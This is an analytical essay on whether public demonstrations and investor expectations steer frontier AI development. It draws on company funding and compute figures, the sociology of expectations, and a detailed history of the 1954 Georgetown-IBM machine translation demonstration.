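# How Demonstrations and Investor Expectations Shape Frontier AI Development

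## The claim that demonstrations and investors steer AI development

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and several developers pay for them partly with outside funding. They raise much of that funding through demonstrations. A demonstration is a prepared presentation of what a technology can do, given to an audience whose support matters. Examples include a launch video and a private session in which a prospective investor watches a model write software.

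Some critics hold that the search for money changes the technology itself. Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, addressed the US Senate banking committee in 2026. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* blamed "skewed market incentives that have shaped the development of AI" for the gap between hopes for the technology and public pessimism about it. This broad claim is easier to check in steps.

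### Three links

The claim has the form of a chain:

1. Demonstrations raise expectations. An expectation is a publicly shared statement about what a technology will become, on which people act now.
2. Expectations bring in money and staff.
3. The need to keep money and staff coming sets what the developer builds next.

Suppose a developer demonstrates an AI agent that plans and books a whole trip from one request, and viewers conclude that such agents will soon handle most office errands. A fund buys shares in the company at a price that makes sense only if the viewers are right, and engineers join because they expect the same thing. A year later the company needs more money, and investors want to see progress on office errands. Its managers therefore move researchers to that work from another project, perhaps one on getting the model to admit when it is unsure.

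Each step can happen without leading to the next. Investors may like a demonstration but base their decisions only on sales, or they may invest more without changing the research plan. If each of the three links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only about a one-in-three chance.

### What counts as steering

Steering means changing which capabilities developers build, or in what order. A developer that raises twice the money, buys twice the chips and works through the same list of projects sooner has not been steered. A developer also has not been steered if it gives a long-planned coding tool the biggest slot at its launch event because investors like coding tools, since only its publicity has changed. Increased spending can be hard to distinguish from steering because some projects become affordable only at a larger scale. The extra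 money counts as steering if it changes the order of projects.

The definition compares what the developer built with what it would have built if no investor had been watching. Nobody can observe that second case directly, which is the main reason the claim is hard to test.

Investors might also steer a whole field without changing any one company's plans, by funding some companies and not others. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) re-examined 14 leading startups of early 2024 and found that nine had stalled and fallen behind, judged by valuation. It also describes capital moving from pure research towards practical applications. The valuation of Anysphere, which makes a coding assistant, rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025. But valuations are a poor guide to research agendas, and the report attributes the move partly to a change in the product market, where general-purpose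 models are becoming interchangeable.

### The separate claim about safety

A second claim is often made alongside the first, that developers and their backers undervalue safety work because its success means that a harm did not occur. Safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to prevent harm from AI systems. If a safeguard stops a model from helping someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital operates as usual. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the safeguard was needed, but can watch a demonstration of a new capability.

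The natural standard for judging whether developers undervalue safety work is what they would spend on it if everyone could see the harms they had prevented, so a small safety budget does not by itself show that they undervalue it. Either of the two claims could also be true without the other. A developer with no outside investors might still neglect work whose results its managers cannot see, and investors who feared lawsuits might push a developer towards more safety work.

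### Where the money comes from

Developers draw on five sources of money, in very different proportions. Venture capital funds and other private investors buy new shares before a company's stock trades publicly, and they gain if later buyers pay more. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one such round in late May 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), which examines the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. S&P Global counted 15 Anthropic rounds in four years, or roughly one every three months. A company that sells shares this frequently has to satisfy new buyers almost continuously, and the third link depends on that condition.

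Cloud partners, the companies that rent out data centres, often invest in developers, which then spend much of the money on their services. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Myers West. OpenAI's costs for 2025 were $34 billion, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public. Close to half went to Microsoft, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out. Such an investor earns from the developer's cloud spending as well as from its share price, so it may care more about products that use a lot of computing power than about ones that impress an audience.

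Debt is a smaller source of funding for Anthropic, which owes $6.2 billion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). Lenders to the industry increasingly accept chips as collateral. Public shares are the newest source of funding. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 through its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

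Customers also fund AI development. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses companies. OpenAI relied much more on outside funding in 2025, when its revenue of $13.07 billion covered less than two-fifths of its costs.

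So Anthropic no longer needs investors to fund its current operations, but it needs them, or far more customers, to pay for what it has promised to buy. Nolan puts its spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Tully found seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that amount cannot be canceled. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Today's purchases therefore rest on forecasts. That makes the third link plausible, though it gives managers as much reason to please customers as to please shareholders.

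Google DeepMind, by contrast, sits inside a parent company with large profits from other businesses. According to Myers West, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported $130.65 billion of capital spending on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Google's shareholders have expectations too, but DeepMind does not have to win its next budget from a venture fund.

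### How developers divide computing power and staff

Computing power, or "compute", is the main thing a developer has to ration. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, while Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference, which means running finished models for users, and research and development, which had the larger share in 2024.

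Training the models that the public uses takes up a small share of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If investors do steer development, they probably do it in this other work, where managers decide which ideas to try and outsiders see almost nothing.

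Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at three companies. The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's own projections and is the least certain.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
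| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Staff costs appear as a single sum, so these figures don't show how many people do safety work and how many build products. Slightly more is known about compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate it. The company estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Some safety work also uses compute outside research. OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20%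 compute overhead*.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a fixed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must therefore come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers worsens their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each one arrives, but makes service worse later on. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers stand to gain once the capability research is finished.

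Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even when this makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

### Four rival explanations

Developers might build what they build because customers pay for it. According to Tully, the number of businesses spending over $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 about a year later. A company growing that fast hardly needs investors to tell it what sells. Capabilities that look impressive in demonstrations but sell badly, or the reverse, would help distinguish customer demand from the influence of demonstrations and investors. Rao's protected minimum suggests that present customers don't decide everything, though it could serve future customers. Investors also watch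 sales closely, so some of what looks like investor pressure may be customer demand passed on by investors.

Technical feasibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers can only build and demonstrate what their methods allow. A research advance may make possible both an impressive demonstration in March and a related product in September, without the demonstration having any effect on the product. Dates help somewhat, because the response to a demonstration cannot have started a project that was already under way. Stronger evidence of steering would be a developer that kept pursuing a promised capability after its own experiments had gone badly.

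Competition between developers would also produce much of the same behaviour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Myers West's testimony also partly supports this explanation. In that account, market concentration and a perceived race influenced developers' choice to build very large models, and the heavy borrowing came afterwards, so funding followed that choice, at least at first. Comparing Google DeepMind with developers that must raise funds could separate the two explanations, but imperfectly, because DeepMind may follow a rival that investors have steered.

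Finally, founders and researchers may be building what they believe in. At Anthropic they have the power to do so. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the business partners that own stock mostly hold shares without votes. Investors in such a company can't order a change of direction, so any influence they have must come from their freedom not to buy the next issue of shares. But they also choose whom to back, and they may well choose founders who already share their hopes, which would make the influence of belief very hard to separate from that of money.

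### What each kind of evidence can test

Researchers can test whether demonstrations raise expectations by studying how companies stage them and by running event studies, which measure how asset prices move around the date of a news event beyond what the wider market explains. Price movements are only indirect evidence of whether expectations bring in money, because a company receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares at a higher price. The hardest link to test is whether the need for money changes what a company builds. Natural experiments, which use chance circumstances unrelated to the outcome, come closest to establishing cause there. Company records can show why managers made particular decisions, and auditors can check whether developers tune their models to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare them, although such tuning may be meant for customers as well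 as investors. Historians can trace all three links through a single technology but can't rerun events without the demonstration. Theorists, including economists who model over-investment, can work out how the chain might operate and what else should be true if it does. The claim about safety needs separate evidence from developers' safety spending and from studies in other fields of how people reward prevention.

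## Theory: how promises about a technology become requirements

A theory usually called the sociology of expectations addresses the third link in the chain, from the need for money to the choice of what to build. Sociologists developed it from the early 1990s, before the current AI industry, in studies of chemicals, transplant surgery and new materials. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial on the field by four of its main contributors.

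These researchers study what people do because someone made a forecast, rather than whether the forecast will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. They think promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when investors have no practical results to judge.

### The promise–requirement cycle

The central claim, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). A researcher who says that a technology will do something is at first only asking for support. Once a sponsor gives that support, the researcher owes a result and has to organise the work around producing it.

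Van Lente studied membranes, which are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. To see how the cycle would work in this field, suppose some chemists announce that membranes will one day replace factory distillation, which uses a lot of energy. Nobody has such a membrane yet, and the promise is vague. A ministry that wants industry to save energy asks what the chemists would need. They now have to specify a goal, such as a membrane that separates two particular gases at a certain rate and lasts a year. The ministry then pays for a programme to produce it.

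While the programme runs, the chemists work in what the theory calls a protected space. They needn't make a profit or even a useful product, as long as they are getting closer to the agreed function. But they have less freedom to change direction. If one of them finds that the material would be better at cleaning blood, the grant is still for separating gases. When the money runs out, they report their results, revise the promise and apply again. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, note that repeating this cycle can narrow the gap between the promise and the technical work, but doesn't always.

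Van Lente drew his evidence from three case studies of very different sizes. The smallest was a single research project at AKZO, a chemicals company, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. The second followed the field of membrane technology as it formed around the promise of a technology that did not yet exist. Van Lente and Arie Rip published that case separately in 1998 with the subtitle "From Rhetorics to Social Reality", arguing that people talked about membrane technology as a field before it became one. The largest case was the international race to develop high-definition television. In a race, a promise can bind governments and companies that never made it, because they have to explain why if they stay out.

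When one company's promise influences another company, the theory is hard to separate from competition, one of the rival explanations for what AI developers build. If one company promises an AI agent that can run an office and a second company starts work on the same thing, both the promise and competition with the first company have influenced the second.

The theory also needs to distinguish between kinds of obligation, because a promise steers development only when it commits the developer to something specific. Anthropic's contracts for computing power turned a forecast of demand into an obligation to pay, but the company could earn the money with any capability that sells.

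### Pig organs, a documented case

Brown and Michael give a fuller account of who promised what and who responded in their study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They used published material going back at least two decades, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy staff, and focus groups with members of the public.

By the 1980s, doctors had largely given up on transplanting animal tissue into people. New methods of gene transfer revived the idea, because scientists hoped to give pig tissue some of the markers by which the human immune system recognises the body's own tissue. In the early 1990s, a leading British company in the field expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A surgeon recalled that a prominent scientist had raised unrealistic hopes and that a pharmaceutical company had believed them. Another researcher pointed out that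 drug companies also had a commercial interest, since transplant patients need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Kidney patients' associations also pushed hard for the technology.

The resulting agenda was narrow. Researchers concentrated on hyperacute rejection, the very fast immune attack on a transplanted animal organ, because they believed the rest would be fairly easy once they had overcome it. It wasn't, because there were further immune barriers. Even the regulator had organised itself around the promise. An official told Brown and Michael that the regulatory committee included a transplant surgeon because everyone had expected whole organs, but had no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although animal cells might also have been used to treat the brain.

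This comes close to steering as defined earlier, since a specific alternative, brain-cell treatments, got less attention. But it isn't proof, because patients were dying for lack of donor organs, and researchers might have put whole organs first even if no company had promised anything. The interviewees were also looking back on a disappointment, which tends to make people remember the hopes as more foolish and the warnings as clearer than they were.

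### What it means to call an expectation performative

A statement is performative when making it performs an action, as when a registrar declares a couple married. Sociologists apply the word to expectations because a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises Borup and colleagues as arguing that promoting a technology brings in investment, talented people and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to succeed.

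Evidence that expectations change what people do is often mistaken for evidence of a stronger claim, that they change it in ways that help the expectation come true. The pig-organ promises were performative in the weaker sense, since money moved and a regulator chose its experts accordingly, but pig kidneys did not become routine. The weaker claim is enough for the question of whether investors steer AI development, because a developer that spends two years on a promised capability and fails has still been steered. The stronger claim is also much harder to establish, because a technology that was going to work anyway will attract confident promises and later succeed.

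Doubt can be performative too. A biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that stem cells would run into the same obstacles as pig organs. Brown and Michael point out that this claim makes it a little harder for stem-cell researchers to win allies, so the sceptic is also taking part in the contest for support.

Promises can also hold a technology back. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics made from organic materials and drug delivery. Broad promises worked well in policy debates, but companies were reluctant to invest in any particular product because nobody had said what customers would want, so each waited for someone else to move first. If this is common, the vaguest promises may help raise money but give little guidance on how to spend it. That would matter a great deal for a goal as loosely defined as artificial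 general intelligence.

### Past hopes and distance from the laboratory

Brown and Michael were mainly interested in how people use the memory of earlier promises. Everyone they interviewed gave much the same account of pig organs, in which early optimism was followed by obstacles. The interviewees disagreed about whether the same would happen with stem cells, which were then the new hope. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of pig transplants thought it would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person, unlike growing human cells, goes against basic biology. The researcher who predicted brick walls worked at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, where much of the interest in cloning began, and blamed exaggeration in new fields generally on the pressure to raise money.

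To explain the difference, Brown and Michael used the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The trough is a dip in uncertainty among people who use research results without producing them. Uncertainty is higher among the people who do the experiments, because they have seen how often these go wrong. It is also higher among outsiders who are committed to a rival technology or opposed on moral or political grounds. Brown and Michael added that the trough had narrowed over time for pig organs, as more people learned of the difficulties.

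If AI follows the same pattern, an investor at a private demonstration sits near the bottom of the trough. The investor has seen the system work, unlike most of the public, but hasn't seen the failed runs. A demonstration would then create certainty partly because the developers choose how much of the research the audience sees.

Scientists who start companies often make the boldest claims, which is an obvious difficulty for the model. Brown and Michael answer that these people are uncertain as researchers but, as entrepreneurs, become users of their own results and speak with a user's confidence, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a cautious scientist confirms it and a confident one can be reclassified as an entrepreneur. Brown and Michael also acknowledge that their fieldwork was small, and "distance" is partly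 a matter of judgement. The optimistic surgeon, for example, had done immunological research and counts as distant only because the question was about stem cells.

They also argue that entrepreneurs can gain from an early rise in a company's share value, while investors, patients and policymakers are harmed most if the promise later fails. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another new field, so they have little reason not to exaggerate. This is an argument about how such markets work, and the interviews did not measure it. It should hold best where founders can sell their shares early, and much less well where most of their wealth stays tied up in the company for years.

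### Companies that sell forecasts

Like founders and scientists, companies that sell knowledge about the future produce expectations. In 2010 the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams described these companies as "promissory organisations". Their main example was industry analysts, above all Gartner, which sells forecasts and assessments of suppliers to businesses deciding what technology to buy. Gartner's Magic Quadrant chart scores suppliers on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. A software company that wants a good position on the chart has a reason to build, or at least announce, whatever the analysts believe the market will need.

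Expectations can also influence development through customers. A buyer who reads that a certain kind of software is about to become standard may ask every supplier for it, and the suppliers will then see real demand. Anyone who later looked at their sales would conclude that customers had directed development, although the customers got the idea from a forecast. So evidence that AI developers follow customer demand does not entirely rule out the influence of expectations.

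Gartner also drew the best-known picture of hype, the "hype cycle", a curve that plots expectations against time. Expectations shoot up after a technical advance, peak, collapse into a trough of disillusionment, and then climb gently to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Companies use the chart to decide when to invest, so it can also be performative. A manager who believes that a technology is about to enter the trough may cut its budget and so help cause the fall.

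Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, collects some criticisms of the curve. Scholars have called it a folk theory, inaccurate and too simple, and have warned that it leaves out much of what drives innovation and can mislead the people who rely on it. Some technologies never recover to reach a plateau, and others have more than one peak. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two waves of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, one in the 1970s and one around 2000. In both, the promises suited the mood of the time and drew support from hopes for related technologies, but the social dynamics within the two periods differed. Borup and Konrad likewise observe that expectations can grow again after a collapse, either unchanged or in a new form.

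*Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) traces hopes for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, through science, policy and markets. Each had its own ways of producing expectations, from certain kinds of scientific article to market forecasts. The paper concludes that the hype was better described as a wave moving through time and from place to place than as a cycle in time alone. If so, scientists could already be losing enthusiasm while investors were still gaining it, and a single curve would hide this difference. Anyone testing the theory on AI would therefore need to measure the expectations of researchers, investors and officials separately.

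### Two papers on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Two recent papers apply these ideas to AGI by examining what the leaders of AI companies have said in public.

Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the term "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them yet. Ordinary hype makes people feel that an opportunity is about to close, and it fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype can last for decades because its promises never reach a point where they can be seen to fail. The paper draws on blog posts, interviews, manifestos, company documents and US Senate testimony, and sorts this material into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on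 government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. On money, for example, the paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists profit from this vagueness, and that frightening predictions can hold attention as well as hopeful ones.

The paper describes itself as theoretical, and its evidence can illustrate the argument but can't test it. It gives no rule for choosing the statements it quotes. It says that changing forecasts of AGI's arrival often reflect funding cycles and competition, but it supports this by quoting different people in different years, without comparing the dates of their forecasts with those of any funding rounds. One of its examples fits badly. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028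 at 50%, which is a long-range promise but not an indefinite one. The paper also wrongly places a May 2023 Senate hearing before an open letter from March of that year that called for a pause in AI training.

Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible and that the promises have often produced no tangible progress. AI's advances since then have made that a weak premise. The argument about money does not depend on it, because a promise can attract investment and redirect work whether or not it comes true.

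Barkett's material is much narrower and the method more explicit. The paper compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten thousand words by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text's wording and omissions support the position of whoever wrote it. Despite their different styles, Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays:

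- Each author appears to stand apart from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Each presents AI as the next stage of history instead of the result of particular decisions. Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age".
- Each admits to risks in a way that leaves the optimistic conclusion standing.
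- Each makes companies like the author's own seem necessary to the future without discussing them as businesses. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

Barkett infers that the pattern comes at least partly from the two companies' position, because rivals with such different cultures had good reasons to sound different. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the similarity, that two texts cannot show how readers responded, and that the paper has no comparable company that behaved otherwise. The paper's reading of the third move is also debatable. Amodei's essay lists things that would slow progress, such as the speed of physical experiments, and Barkett accepts that this is a real attempt to set limits. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the admissions have no effect on the argument.

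Neither paper examines what the companies built. At best, both describe how developers produce expectations, which is the first step in the chain. A quotation in Belsunces Gonçalves raises a doubt about the role of investors even in that step. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would help cure terrible diseases and let people "colonize the galaxy". DeepMind doesn't depend on venture funds, yet this promise is as grand as any other in the two papers. Perhaps DeepMind has to impress its parent company, recruits and governments instead, or perhaps the leaders of AI companies talk this way because they believe it.

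### Ways the theory could fail

The most serious weakness of the sociology of expectations is that it can explain almost any outcome. If a promised technology arrives, researchers can say the promise attracted the necessary resources. If it fails, they can say inflated expectations led to disappointment. If nothing happens, they can say the promise was too open-ended and everyone waited. Each explanation may be right in its own case, but a theory that fits all three outcomes afterwards gives little guidance beforehand. Borup and Konrad acknowledged in 2004 that expectations work differently in different fields and that researchers did not understand these differences well.

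Relying on case studies adds to the problem because researchers tend to choose technologies that attracted attention. They therefore see few promises that everyone ignored and few technologies that developed quietly. The studies also rarely show what people would have built without the promises. Brown and Michael name a neglected alternative to whole pig organs, but they can't say how much work it would have received otherwise.

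Defenders have a good reply to the first objection, which is that the theory is mainly about where effort goes, so it shouldn't be expected to predict whether the effort succeeds. Xenotransplantation failed to deliver on schedule, but researchers can still check whether the promise changed the choice of problems, the flow of money and the membership of a committee, and what they find could count against the theory. The lack of a comparison is harder to answer, but dated records help. If a project was missing from a company's plans in January, appeared in a public promise in March and had a team in April, and if managers' messages gave the promise as the reason, then customer demand and technical opportunity become less convincing as complete explanations. Older episodes with well-kept records, such as the 1954 public demonstration of machine translation, are useful for the same reason. *The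 rise and fall of promises* (Gaillard and Hachana, 2025) proposes a preliminary method for tracing promises in science and technology.

The theory also leads to testable predictions about AI developers. The first builds on the earlier idea of watching what a developer does after its experiments go badly. The theory predicts that the developer will stick with a capability it has publicly promised for longer than with an unannounced project that had looked equally good and then did equally badly. If developers drop both kinds of project at the same rate, the promise made no difference. The comparison has to account for other reasons to stick with an announced project, since companies announce the projects they already believe in most, and customers have been told to expect the product.

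The second prediction follows from the work on waiting games. A specific promise, such as an agent that can file a company's tax return by next spring, should change which projects get staff and computing power. A general promise of AGI should bring in money but have much less effect on which projects come first. If developers' plans shifted just as much after vague promises as after specific ones, the theory's central mechanism, the step in which a promise becomes a definite requirement, would not explain the shifts.

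A survey could test the certainty trough by asking researchers, investors and critics how likely a given capability is by a given date. If the theory is right, investors who have seen demonstrations but never worked on the models should be the most confident. This is the prediction most likely to fail in AI. Legg was a co-founder of an AI laboratory when he made the 2011 forecast, long before AGI was a popular investment. If researchers who train the models turn out to be more confident than investors, the confidence may be spreading from the laboratories to investors.

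## Historical cases: four public demonstrations and what was built afterwards

Four well-known demonstrations left enough records of grants, products and later inspections to help check these ideas: a computer that translated Russian in 1954, Douglas Engelbart's display of interactive computing in 1968, the desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and the quiz victory of IBM's Watson in 2011. The questions for each are what the audience saw, who chose the material, who paid afterwards, what was built with the money, and how well it worked when someone checked.

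The translation demonstration has the fullest technical record. Enough of its dictionary survives for anyone to redo parts of the demonstration by hand, and a government committee examined the whole field twelve years later.

### A computer translates Russian, January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists, scientists and government officials a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Until then, researchers had worked on machine translation only in theory, on paper or with punched-card simulations, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

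The idea came from Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He was sceptical when he went to the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 1952, but left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. His friend Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, agreed to collaborate. IBM had a new computer to sell, the 701, and was only beginning to develop computers for non-military uses.

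At the demonstration, an operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and a printer produced the English a few seconds later. The program translated more than 60 sentences, mostly about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". A dozen or two were about law, politics, military affairs and other subjects. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), gives the speed as two and a half lines per second, which is the printer's rated speed. Further down, it gives the translation speed as one sentence every six or seven seconds.

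IBM explained that Georgetown's linguists wrote the sentences first and then worked out how to code the dictionary to produce the correct English translations. The dictionary had 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and six rules determined which equivalent to use and the word order.

### How one sentence came out right

Each dictionary entry could carry three number codes. The first specified which rule to apply, and the other two were signals for the rules that applied to neighbouring entries. Most newspapers quoted the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The program processed it as follows, with the Russian in the spelling that Georgetown used.

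| Russian | English choices | What decided the choice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | There was only one choice. | magnitude |
| ugl- + -a | stem: coal / angle; ending: of / nothing | Code 222 on the ending selected the stem's second meaning. The stem had no code 23, so the ending became "of" and moved in front. | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | There was only one choice. | is determined |
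| otnoshyenyi- + -yem | stem: relation / the relation; ending: by / nothing | Code 25 on the next word's ending selected "the relation". The stem had no code 23, so "by" moved in front. | by the relation |
| dlyin- + -i | stem: length; ending: of / nothing | The stem had no code 23, so "of" moved in front. | of length |
| dug- + -i | stem: arc; ending: of / nothing | The stem had no code 23, so "of" moved in front. | of arc |
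| k | to / for | Code 221 on the next word's stem selected the first meaning. | to |
| radyius- + -u | stem: radius; ending: to / nothing | Code 23 on *k* selected "nothing", which prevented a second "to". | radius |

Some of this reflects real Russian grammar. The words for "angle" and "coal" take different endings here, *-a* and *-ya*, so the program could have told *ugla* from *uglya* in other sentences too. Its handling of the preposition *k* reflects the grammar less. *K* has many possible translations, and the program chose the right one because its dictionary offered only two and the word for "radius" carried the code for "to".

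Other codes worked only for the sentences they were written for. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code in the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the word just before the verb is "compounds", so the linguists gave "compounds" the code for "constitutes". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The Russian for "Vladimir is the director" can use the same verb, and the program would have translated it as "appears" even if "director" had been added to its dictionary.

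The linguists also left out many difficulties. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

Other research groups wrongly suspected that the computer had merely retrieved whole sentences from its memory. Georgetown's researchers later defended the program as a real one built on linguistic principles. Hutchins accepts this defence for the chemistry sentences only. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have adapted "TNT is prepared from coal" to many other substances. But the codes for the other sentences were made specifically for the demonstration, and newspapers preferred to quote those sentences, so readers judged the system by the part that was hardest to extend. Three years after the demonstration, Dostert conceded in *Brief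 History Of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957) that some of the operations had been ad hoc.

### The forecast

IBM was open about how small the experiment was. Its press release gave the number of words and rules, said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. The newspapers reported most of this, along with Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might be "an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the New York Times report, which said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

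The audience could not judge how much work each additional word would take. Dostert estimated that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific literature in general. That seems a modest increase from six to anyone who doesn't know how closely the codes fitted the chosen sentences. By 1957, Georgetown's analysis of Russian noun and verb endings alone took some 500 programming statements. Statements and rules are different units, but the figure suggests that the estimate was far too low. Viewers of recent staged AI videos face much the same difficulty, since they can tell little from a few good results about how much work the next thousand would take.

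Reactions partly fit the certainty trough. The journalists, who had seen only the results, were impressed, while other researchers thought the publicity premature and were years away from showing anything themselves. Dostert was an exception, because he helped produce the results and was among the most confident people involved.

### Who paid, and when

According to the 2004 account, Georgetown had no official support for further work until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. Dostert likewise described the research in between as very limited. The dates don't support the usual story that the demonstration won Georgetown its money, or the claim in the longer of Hutchins's accounts that funds from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were its "immediate result".

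The CIA had also been interested before the demonstration. *Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a senior CIA official's statement to Congress, dates the agency's interest from 1951, and the CIA sent people to the 1952 conference that converted Dostert. At least some officials did not take the demonstration as proof. When the CIA sounded out the Defense Department in early 1955 about one of Dostert's proposals, the department's representatives declined to fund it, but said they would be very interested once its feasibility had been "firmly established". A year earlier, Dostert had told an audience that included government officials that feasibility was "definitely established".

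MIT had no working system to show, but it received the first federal grant for machine translation in 1954, as See (1964) reported in *Science*.

The demonstration may have had its largest effect on American funding through its influence on Soviet research. Dmitrij Panov, who would soon direct Soviet work on machine translation, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the program run. By 1956 his institute had built its own English-to-Russian system and acknowledged the connection with the American experiment. Dostert wrote that the Soviet announcement was "not unrelated" to renewed American support. In June 1956 Georgetown received $100,000, of which $65,000 was CIA money passed through the National Science Foundation. One side's promise had put pressure on the other, as in the race to develop high-definition television.

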